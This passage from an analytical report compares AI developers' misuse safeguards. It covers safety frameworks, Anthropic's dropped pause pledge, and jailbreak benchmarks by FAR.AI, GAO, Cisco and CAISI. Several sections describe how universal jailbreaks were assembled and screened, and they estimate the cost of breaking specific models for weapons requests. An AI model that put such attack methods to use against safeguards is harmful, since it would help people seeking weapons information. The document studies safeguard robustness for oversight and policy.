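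Measuring every model against a fixed baseline solves much of this problem. OpenAI measures help against the tools of 2021 and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, so earlier models can't make a new one look harmless. But both companies let the baseline move again when they consider rivals' safeguards. The reply is weaker against a release that is no better than what anyone can already download, because even many such releases together would add nothing to what an attacker can do. In practice, though, developers usually release a model because it is better, cheaper or easier to run than existing ones, and any of these advantages could also help an attacker.

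### What the view predicts

If protection follows capability, equally capable models should have about equal protection, whoever makes them. Lagging developers should also add safeguards when their models reach the capability level at which the leaders added theirs. A company whose models match Claude Opus 4 nine months after its launch should have comparable protection about nine months after Anthropic did. Since Gleave estimates that building the safeguards takes about a year, the company would need to start before its models reach that level.

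Anthropic's different treatment of Opus and Sonnet fits the view, but it mostly shows that the company followed its if-then policy. Comparing companies is more informative, provided that the comparison is based on dangerous capabilities rather than general rankings and uses a fixed baseline. Otherwise any developer could excuse weak safeguards by citing its weakest rival, and no gap in protection would count against the view.

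Biology from mid-2025 onwards is a good test of this view. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. So none of the four can easily explain weak biological safeguards on those models by saying that the models lack such capabilities.

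## The view that outside pressure works with a delay

The gap in protection could also be temporary. On this more hopeful view, a leading developer works out how to build a safeguard and what it costs, outsiders ask why its rivals don't have one, and the rivals add one within a year or two. FAR.AI's July 2026 tests offer some support. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, defences already existed for every class of attack that succeeded, and the most robust safeguards came from more than a year of steady investment. A single test could not distinguish a company that started a year late from one that never meant to start.

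The supposed delay makes this view hard to refute unless someone says how long the delay should be, because any record is consistent with developers catching up eventually.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic has made this idea part of its strategy. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, it lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among its values and adds that "the market agrees" that building secure and reliable systems is a shared responsibility. Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller account in a February 2026 review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that introduced AI Safety Levels. It had hoped the policy's announcement would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones, in a race where "different industry players are incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". Such policies might then become voluntary standards or shape the law.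 When a model reached a dangerous capability level, Anthropic would add the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that the commitments never had to be ironclad, because a company that has publicly tied a standard to safe development would be embarrassed to fall short and would work to avoid it. He also thinks governments will find it much easier to require something developers already do than something nobody does. Either mechanism can work on a rival that doesn't care about biological weapons, as long as it dislikes bad publicity or expects a law.

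### How the frameworks spread

The main historical evidence for this view is the spread of frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In August 2024, METR found detailed policies at only two other companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but by December 2025 it counted twelve in all. Anthropic takes some credit for this, and notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require such documents. It also says that some companies have built classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own. These classifiers are better evidence for this view than the frameworks are, because they directly block some misuse.

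The timing fits the theory less well. METR's index already listed the same twelve companies when xAI's framework was a draft and OpenAI's was still in beta. Nine of them therefore published between August 2024 and roughly the spring of 2025, around the February deadline they had accepted in Seoul, and the count then stopped growing. METR lists six signatories with no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. This looks more like companies meeting a deadline than gradually imitating a leader. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, likewise argues that shared regulatory pressure could explain why the frameworks resemble one another. Still, governments might not have asked for frameworks if three companies hadn't already published examples.

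Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, points out in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025) that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. He accepts that competition can fix faults that upset customers, but distinguishes pressure to be safer from ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. Even a race to the top that works can leave a dangerous gap. If a lagging developer's model reaches a dangerous capability level six months after the leader's, but its safeguards arrive 17 months after the leader's, attackers have eleven months with a capable and poorly protected model.

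### Six channels of pressure

Some kinds of outside pressure reach a developer much faster than others. Criticism from researchers at rival companies is probably the quickest, since they can notice a missing model card on the day of a launch. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But critics who work for a competitor have an obvious conflict of interest, and a company can often quiet them by publishing something with little substance.

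Legislators can write to a company and ask for an answer by a certain date. If the company replies, it has put its position in writing and may find that position awkward to abandon later. A single legislator usually can't compel a reply, so the letter works mainly as a warning that a hearing or a bill may follow.

Large businesses often check a supplier's risks before they sign a contract. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies building products on a model could use assessments of frameworks to understand the liabilities they might inherit. Such checks cover misuse by the buyer's own staff and customers but do little about a stranger who misuses the same model elsewhere, so the externality from the weak-incentive view remains.

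Governments have more reason than private buyers to care about harm to third parties. FAR.AI proposes that governments could award public contracts only to developers whose models meet its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of known attacks that a frontier model should withstand.

Investors can sell their shares, and a listed company must disclose its material risks and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. This pressure applies mostly to listed companies. It also concerns harm to shareholders, which was Chakravorti's complaint about Anthropic's prospectus.

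Disclosure laws take a long time to pass, but they apply even to companies that don't care about their reputation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. One such fine would not persuade a firm to buy the $50 million safeguard in the earlier example. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #179 Part 2* as essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws.

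The table gives rough estimates of how soon each channel should produce a first visible response. Robust safeguards would take longer, about a year if Gleave is right.

| Channel | Sign it would leave | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' researchers | A new or revised document shortly after a complaint | Days to weeks |
| Legislators' questions | A dated letter and a written reply or new promise | One to three months |
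| Enterprise buyers | Safeguard terms in contracts, or lost sales | Three months to a year, as contracts come up for renewal |
| Government purchasing | Test requirements in tenders, or rejected bids | One to two years |
| Investors | A fall in the share price after bad test results, or new risk warnings in filings | Days for prices, up to a year for filings |
| Disclosure laws | Documents clustered around a legal deadline, and later fines | One to three years after a bill's introduction |

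One of these signs is already visible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

### Copying documents without copying protection

The main weakness of the optimistic view is that most of the signs in the table are documents. A few capable employees can write a framework in weeks by adapting someone else's. Building and maintaining classifiers takes many more people and annoys customers.

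METR's breakdown of the twelve frameworks suggests that the easier parts spread most widely. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities. xAI's framework sets thresholds but lacks both the halting conditions and the commitment to such tests.

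Stelling and colleagues examined the promises in more detail, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, gave less credit for "may" than for "will", and took weighted averages of the scores. Two researchers scored the promises initially, and two others checked the scores. In the table, "risk treatment" means the safeguards, security and monitoring that a company promises, and "risk analysis" includes how it sets its thresholds.

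| Company | Overall | Risk treatment | Governance | Risk identification | Risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% | 11% | 16% |
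| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% | 7% | 5% |

The deliberately high standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. A framework that took the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. SaferAI helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

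xAI's row is the most telling. It matches Google DeepMind on identifying risks but has the lowest score of all on treating them, which is roughly what copying a document without the protection would look like. The scores can't settle the matter, because the researchers judged only whether a promise was present in the text. They did not judge whether it was well designed, and a company can do more than it promises or less, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card.

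The documents still seem somewhat informative. Of the four companies whose models FAR.AI attacked, Anthropic and OpenAI score highest on risk treatment, followed by Google DeepMind and then xAI, and their models resisted attack in roughly that order. Four companies are too few to prove much, and careful companies probably write more careful documents anyway.

Some frameworks also became weaker after publication. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised outside red-teaming of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in certain cases. By August, xAI had dropped the red-teaming promise and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified the edits, though Stelling and colleagues caution that internal practice may not have changed.

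The lag view has produced one dated forecast. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported promising steps at some lagging companies that could help close the gap by the next edition. By July 2026, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, but xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, and both xAI and DeepSeek had dropped from a D to an F. The index covers much more than misuse, and the new edition added criteria on safety incidents and military use, so weaker safeguards may not explain the falls. For frameworks alone, its reviewers gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D and DeepSeek, which has published no framework, an F.

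### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic, the company that started the race, withdrew its most demanding promise in version 3.0 of its policy. It had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The new version also turned some of the strictest future measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

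*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, emphasizes that Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without giving a reason. In return, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on overall risk every three to six months. It also committed to making a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable, which in effect writes the race to the top into company policy.

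Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its quick tests could no longer show that biological risks were low, but they couldn't show that the risks were high either, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some future requirements might be impossible for one company to meet, since RAND considers full protection of a model's parameters against the most capable states "currently not possible".

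Karnofsky adds that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" for Anthropic's risk assessments to conclude that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have forced a very damaging pause. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". This considerably limits what a race to the top can achieve. Rivals may copy a filter that burdens them a little, but Anthropic no longer expects them to join it in a long delay. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

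In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make other companies less willing to bear costs for safety. He still thinks Anthropic was right to admit the change in advance. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The previous version did say that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach that level first. He suspects it will cite its rivals' conduct to justify going ahead at almost any risk. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time at a significant cost. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris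 Painter, METR's director, liked the new reporting but feared the same "frog-boiling" that had worried Anthropic in its tests of Opus 4.

Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. By July, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's February decision can't explain all of this, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed themselves in 2025 to take rivals' weaker safeguards into account. But Anthropic had broadened its own escape clause before that, in October 2024, so companies may copy one another's exceptions as readily as their safeguards.

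## How much protection differs among hosted models

A developer's promises don't reliably show how hard its model is to misuse, so some testers measure the difficulty directly. The UK AI Security Institute times its own experts while they look for a universal jailbreak, and in December 2025 it published results for biological misuse on two leading systems. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second, released six months later, took them more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The jailbreaks worked about equally well once found, so the stronger safeguards helped by making an attacker do about forty times as much work. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

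The institute does not name the two systems, which could come from the same developer, so the comparison shows how much better a newer system can be but not how far apart developers are at any one time. The institute also compared two recent models from different providers, again on biological misuse, and one took far more expert time to break than the other. Across its latest tests, some systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, while others took specialists many hours. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break.

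Protection also varies within a single model. The institute's experts usually found it much easier to get help with other kinds of misuse than with biological misuse, and some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says that his team at the institute has spent two years testing safeguards with most of the leading developers. He gives the examples of OpenAI and Anthropic, where the team found attacks, reported them and helped to fix them. These two companies' models also did best in FAR.AI's comparison of named developers. The outside testing may be one reason, though a company that takes safeguards seriously is also more likely to invite testers.

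### The same attacks on four flagship models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes FAR.AI's comparison in detail. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks earlier. It accessed all four through the developers' own servers, with the developers' filters in place.

The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details with little or no legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. The specialists disagreed most about the chemical and explosives requests, some of which could have an innocent purpose. But without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all of these requests, so the developers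 evidently considered them off limits too.

The team built its attacks from 67 components, mostly taken from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team fixed every attack in advance, so none adapted to a model's replies.

Trying every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the team used three rounds. In each domain, an attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%). The table counts each attack once if it passed in at least one domain.

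| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok, and nearly half were for Gemini. None were for Claude or GPT. Chance can't explain a gap this large. None of 1,000 random attacks succeeded against Claude or GPT, so the true success rate against either could still be as high as about 0.4%, but the rate against Grok was 6.3%.

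The gap in protection between Gemini and Grok is smaller against an attacker who knows which techniques tend to work. Random attacks produced 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini, but the expert's attacks produced only 1.7 times as many. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, since random and expert attacks nearly always did best in the same domains.

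Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for the leaders' earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the leaders' results don't depend on a single release. The newer version of Grok was better protected than Grok 4.3 on biology but no better in other areas.

The team ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning level throughout, but ran the two leaders, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at a medium level in the first round. Models that reason for longer before answering are generally harder to jailbreak, so if anything, this difference put the two leaders at a disadvantage.

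### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 for Grok is an average, calculated by dividing what the team spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the team also estimated the cost of finding the first.

This attacker tries one random attack at a time. Each attack gets a quick check on eight requests. If it succeeds on at least half of them, the attacker tests it on about a hundred requests to be sure that it is reliable, and stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is roughly

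**price per query × queries per attack tried × attacks tried before one works × correction for near-duplicates**

Suppose that a query costs 3 cents, that 10% of attacks pass the quick check and that 2% are universal. The quick check takes 8 queries, and the confirmation test takes another 95 for the one attack in ten that passes, so the attacker sends 17.5 queries per attack on average. They try about 50 attacks to find a universal one, which takes 875 queries and costs about $26. The correction raises the estimate if the successful attacks are mostly variations on one idea, because a single weakness is harder to find by chance than several separate ones.

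The next table gives the team's estimates for this attacker.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

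The $14,200 is an estimate based on a statistical rule of thumb: if something never happens in 1,000 tries, one can be 95% confident that it happens less than about 3 times in 1,000. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 attacks on average, which would cost $14,200. The figure is the same wherever the team found no successful attack, so it doesn't show whether Claude is harder to break than GPT, or whether either is harder to break on biology than Grok. An attacker could also get lucky and pay much less.

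The headline comparison of $58 with more than $14,000 mixes the two methods, since $58 is an average and $14,000 is a lower limit. In the second table, which uses one method throughout, breaking Claude or GPT costs at least 139 times as much as breaking Grok on chemical weapons and at least 69 times as much on cyberattacks. The gap for Gemini is at least 24 to 46 times, excluding biology. These differences are still very large, and the true ones may be larger.

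FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, goes further than the technical results when it says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that drew out harmful information in every domain tested. The technical report counts an attack if it passes in any one domain, and none passed for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement's lowest price, $24 for cyberattacks with Grok, appears to be another average. The estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak is $206.

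The dollar amounts are best used for comparing models. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they cover only the price of the queries. They don't include the attacker's time or account for the possibility that a developer will close an account that sends hundreds of dangerous requests. The amounts also depend on the attacker's method. An attacker who skipped the quick check would pay between $719 and $954 to break Grok in the four weaker domains and between $1,900 and $6,200 to break Gemini. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

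### Scoring errors and what the test leaves out

Three automated graders scored each response on whether it complied with the request, whether it was relevant, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. A response had to pass all three. The graders ran on GPT-5.4-mini, whose developer, OpenAI, was one of the companies under test, so it matters that FAR.AI's staff also labelled 600 responses by hand.

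The graders agreed with the human labels 89% of the time. They wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless responses as successful attacks and missed 23.6% of the real successes. These figures slightly overstate the graders' accuracy because, after a first pass with 86% agreement, the staff rechecked only the 84 responses where the graders and the humans had disagreed. Rechecking these could correct human mistakes that had counted against the graders, but it couldn't reveal cases where both were wrong.

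The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low because the graders missed some real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of the requests to score the 75% needed to pass. In biology, where the graders missed a third of real successes, even a perfect attack would then score only about 67% on average and fail. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten of the expert's attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did pass in biology. Still, the clean biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini deserve less confidence than the clean results for Claude and GPT. The staff also checked 200 random responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after reviewing the disagreements, found no successful attacks.

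Wrongly counted successes are a smaller problem. They were most common on chemical requests, at 7.6%, far too low a rate to explain hundreds of universal jailbreaks. The error rates for Grok and Gemini were also similar, so these errors are unlikely to have changed their order.

Timm and colleagues left the strongest attacks out of the test, those that learn from a model's replies and keep adjusting until something works, because they cost too much to run on this scale. Since the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably have universal jailbreaks too. FAR.AI likewise describes its own result as a floor and not a certificate of security.

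The team also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. A response could be specific and relevant but wrong, and a novice who followed it would fail. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Timm and colleagues cite newer work showing that this effect disappears as models become more capable, but they plan to measure the effect in future editions.

Google raised a limitation of this kind in its reply. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, said the results shouldn't be read as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He is right that the test counts successes without weighing how much damage each could do. But it is hard to see how this explains a jailbreak that works on at least 54 of 72 requests, half of which ask for details with hardly any legitimate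 use. SpaceXAI did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

### Smaller differences in other tests

Google and OpenAI have released new models since July. Gray Swan, a company that tests models and runs red-teaming competitions, keeps a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with November 2026 results for several of them. The score is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, so lower is better.

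| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Google is still behind, but its gap with GPT-6.2 Astra is about fourfold on chemical weapons and twofold on biological ones. This could mean that Gemini has improved, or only that the tests differ. Gray Swan reports how often a single attempt succeeds, while FAR.AI looked for attacks that succeed nearly every time. Two models can differ modestly on the first measure and hugely on the second. Neon is also just one of several Gemini 4 models. In a public competition that Gray Swan held the same month, the share of attempts that succeeded varied much more across 24 models, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

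The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found no difference between developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. Two gave them information for building and setting off a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two helped plan physical attacks on the electrical grid. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing, removing content or suspending an account, but the investigators got what they wanted from each in less than 12 hours.

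GAO checked the quality of the answers more thoroughly than most testers do. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post about the full report, says the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies. The investigators also looked for the suggested materials, checked whether buying them would alert the authorities, and visited some of the proposed locations. They did not build anything and could not verify every step. GAO concluded that someone could probably carry out the plans, but not that an attack would succeed.

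The results can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO assigned the four chatbots to the two scenarios at random and published the results under the letters A to D without revealing which was which. Only one of the six possible pairs is Gemini and Grok, so there was a five in six chance that the bomb scenario included ChatGPT or Claude. If it did, the result differs from FAR.AI's test a few months later, which turned up no universal jailbreaks for explosives in OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Either the companies had improved their safeguards by then, or a patient person can get past protection that FAR.AI's fixed attacks could not.

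Another ranking puts the developers in a different order. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, a company that sells security products, gave GPT-5.5 a score of 65.35 in May 2026, compared with 98.32 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Three versions of Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored between 73 and 78. Less than two months later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. But the F5 index covers security in general, and a model can be weak on that and still be well protected against requests for help with a nerve agent.

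### Why the tests disagree

The most important reason is how much effort the attacker is allowed. GAO's investigators could spend up to 24 working hours on each chatbot, and GAO recorded only whether they broke its safeguards. By that standard, both systems in the UK AI Security Institute's first comparison would have failed, although one took forty times as long to break as the other.

Gray Swan's figures for chemical weapons can show how this happens if we assume that every attempt is independent, which is unrealistic because attackers learn and developers close accounts.

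| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, Gemini 4 Neon | Chance of at least one success, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 69% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 76% |

The difference between the two models is fourfold on the first attempt but less than a third by the hundredth. A determined attacker who needs only one answer will probably get it from either model. But a weapon takes many answers, and an attacker who has to try repeatedly for each is much worse off than one with a jailbreak that works three times out of four. FAR.AI's measure is therefore more informative about catastrophic misuse than GAO's, even though GAO's investigators behaved more like real people.

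Tests also differ in whether they score single responses or whole conversations. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to GAO and decided that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its policies, Brinsa reports. GAO judged the conversation as a whole and found that ChatGPT failed. Both results can be accurate, because someone can piece together a plan from answers that look acceptable separately.

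Protection also depends on the subject of the request. Neither of GAO's scenarios involved the CBRN weapons for which Anthropic designed its classifiers. A developer can have excellent protection against requests about biological weapons but only ordinary protection against requests for a plan to attack a power line, which is consistent with what the UK AI Security Institute found when it compared topics within the same model. This difference would make developers look more alike in GAO's tests than in FAR.AI's.

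Testers using the same model may be testing different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions with different layers switched on. In a test that asked for help with evading screening, an early version rarely refused when OpenAI's biological classifiers were off. With the full set of safeguards that customers get, the model refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers. A tester who saw only the early version without classifiers would have concluded that the model was unprotected, and one who saw only the model with full safeguards would have missed that it was relying on a single layer.

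Results can also change after a model's release. SecureBio repeatedly runs a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly steady results between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A comparison of that model's usefulness with a rival's would therefore have depended on when it was made.

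That example also shows that most jailbreak tests don't measure whether a model still answers harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score in FAR.AI's test. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tries to correct for this with a safety index. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind the index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which make models themselves. A developer that widens its filters until they block most biology questions could do very well in FAR.AI's test but get a lower score on this index, which Anthropic's own customers in biology might think is fair.

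## How much protection open-weight models carry

Open-weight models are likely to do worse than hosted ones in safeguard tests even if their developers try just as hard, because downloaded copies run without the developer's filters and users can train out the refusals. The gap is evidence about incentives only if developers could have avoided some of it.

### DeepSeek R1

Much of the early evidence concerns DeepSeek. In February 2025, shortly after R1's release, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that can't be found on Google or easily in textbooks. He said a DeepSeek model had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information.

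Amodei didn't name the version or give any figures, so outsiders have to take his word for the result. He also has an interest in it, since he runs a rival company and spent much of the interview arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China. The result can't hold for every DeepSeek model and every kind of harmful request. That same week, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) reported in *Illusory Safety* that a smaller version of R1 refused almost everything in a standard set of harmful requests when they asked directly. Anthropic may have tested another version, or its questions may have looked more like ordinary science.

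Cisco, which sells security products for AI, published figures from a jailbreaking test it ran with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime and misinformation. An automated program then searched for a jailbreak for each request, and people helped check the results. The assessment cost less than $50. The table's figure for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, comes from SecurityWeek.

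| Model | How customers get it | Requests answered, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open weights | 50 (100%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | Open weights | 48 (96%) |
| GPT-4o, from OpenAI | Hosted | 43 (86%) |
| o1, from OpenAI | Hosted | 13 (26%) |

R1's failure on every request was striking, but Llama failed on only two fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between R1 and GPT-4o is probably real, though it is much smaller than the gap between OpenAI's two models. Most of the variation in this table therefore can't come from the developer's nationality or the release of the weights.

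There is even less support for the usual reading that R1 was uniquely dangerous when it comes to catastrophic misuse. Cisco's breakdown by category reportedly shows R1, Llama and GPT-4o doing equally badly on chemical and biological requests. If so, the test gives no reason to think R1 was worse than GPT-4o at refusing weapons requests. It also doesn't show that the three models were equally weak, because 50 requests over seven categories is only about seven per category. A model that failed on all seven could still have a true failure rate as low as 65%.

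Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have damaged R1's safety, but its test couldn't show whether the cause was those methods or DeepSeek putting little work into refusals. Cisco also advised businesses to buy separate protection, which it sells. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco report, warns against relying on a single attack success rate, because the models it covers ranked differently once longer conversations were included.

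The *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) from Enkrypt AI, another security vendor, rates R1 "highly vulnerable" on CBRN content, but its summary gives no CBRN figure to support this. The report's best-known figure, that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output, covers harmful content in general.

### The American government's test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, reported a much wider gap in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. CAISI considered R1-0528, a revised R1, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

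*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights. This fairly tests what an attacker with a copy could do, but it leaves out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. Three of the American models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4, were available only as hosted services, so they may have had filters that the downloaded DeepSeek models lacked. The requests also included phishing and malware, and a model may not respond to those as it would to requests about nerve agents.

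One of the American models was gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released with open weights in August. NIST's announcement doesn't specify which American models the 8% covers. If it is an average over all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, and that only if the other three answered none. That would be good evidence that an open-weight model can withstand a common jailbreak much better than R1-0528 did.

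CAISI had a political incentive to choose comparisons that flattered American models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement opens with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, describing the comparison as "American vs. adversary AI". He concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement also criticizes DeepSeek's performance, its costs and its repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives. Still, a gap of 86 percentage points is too large for presentation alone to explain, and CAISI has since credited another Chinese developer with better safeguards.

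Not all of CAISI's evaluations cover misuse. Its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered the model's capabilities, its downloads and how closely it followed Chinese government positions in four languages, but reported no test of whether the model would help with an attack. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but not safeguards (CAISI, 2026).

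### DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

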